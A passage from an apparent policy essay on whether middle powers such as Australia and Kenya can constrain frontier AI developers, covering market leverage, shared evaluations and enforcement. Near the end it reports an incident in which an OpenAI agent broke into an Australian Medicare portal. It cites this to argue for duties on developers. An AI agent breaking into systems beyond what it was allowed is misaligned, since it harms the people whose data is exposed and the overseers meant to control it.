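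Choosing not to regulate developers also doesn't guarantee access to their models. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, although Britain had no testing law that could have provoked the restriction.

### Can these countries constrain a frontier developer?

Anton Leicht makes a broader case than Reynolds against trying to constrain frontier developers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, he points to the EU AI Act's delays and fragile enforcement, and to two limits on these countries' power. International agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. And rules that reach companies abroad used to work because few people paid attention to them, but now people do. Leicht adds that these countries suffer AI's disruption while gaining little from AI, so using domestic law to constrain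 frontier developers is now counterproductive, and he argues that they should govern how organisations use AI instead.

The usual reply is that a large market can set conditions because developers want its customers. When companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with Europe's data protection law, for example, they had little reason to keep a laxer version for everyone else. Christoph (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that AI will follow the same pattern, because a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and give European customers thorough documentation while other countries get the minimum. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that what signatories of the EU's Code do for Europe should become the standard worldwide, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

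Each is right about a different part of the Code. If testing for Brussels reveals that a model helps people build weapons, and the developer retrains it, Kenyans get the safer model too. But the developer can easily vary the filters that run alongside the model by country, and it sends its report on the model to the AI Office, not to Kenya's government. A middle power could therefore require any developer selling there to share the report it has already written for Brussels. That would take the developer almost no extra work, so a threat to leave the market over it wouldn't be very credible.

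Countries with small markets have more trouble imposing new requirements. Suppose a developer makes $3 million a year in each of ten countries, and each country requires its own annual evaluation, which costs the developer $5 million. The developer would lose $2 million a year in each country and would do better to leave all ten. If the ten countries accepted a single shared evaluation, the developer would make $25 million a year by staying.

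Joint action would be difficult to arrange. Chatham House researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues expect meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The countries also don't agree on what to forbid. On loss of control, four policies each use a different threshold. The UAE's ethics principles ban AI that hurts or deceives people by itself, New South Wales limits self-replication, India calls for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code includes a duty not to proceed. Countries could more easily agree to recognise each other's test results, because several of their institutes already belong to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation.

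Governments can also use their purchases and assets as leverage. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia can't become self-sufficient in AI but has assets that give it bargaining power. Investment commitments for Australian data centres could exceed A$100 billion, and developers short of computing power need places to build. This gives Australia more leverage than its number of customers would suggest, but it also gives the government a reason to be lenient with the companies it hopes to attract.

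Leicht's alternative also has a gap, which the Medicare breach exposed. No Australian organisation had deployed the agent that broke into the portal, so rules for hospitals, banks and ministries using AI would not have applied, however good they were. Only a duty on the developer could have required OpenAI to control the agent or to report the breach promptly.

Leicht's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. An Australian regulator could fine OpenAI's local business or bar it from government contracts, but it couldn't search an office in San Francisco or make an American court collect a large fine. It would also have to expect pressure from Washington if it tried. A sensible law would require information that developers can easily provide, such as incident reports and existing test results, and back those requirements with penalties the country can impose at home. Regulators can also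 enforce rules on local banks and hospitals without foreign cooperation.
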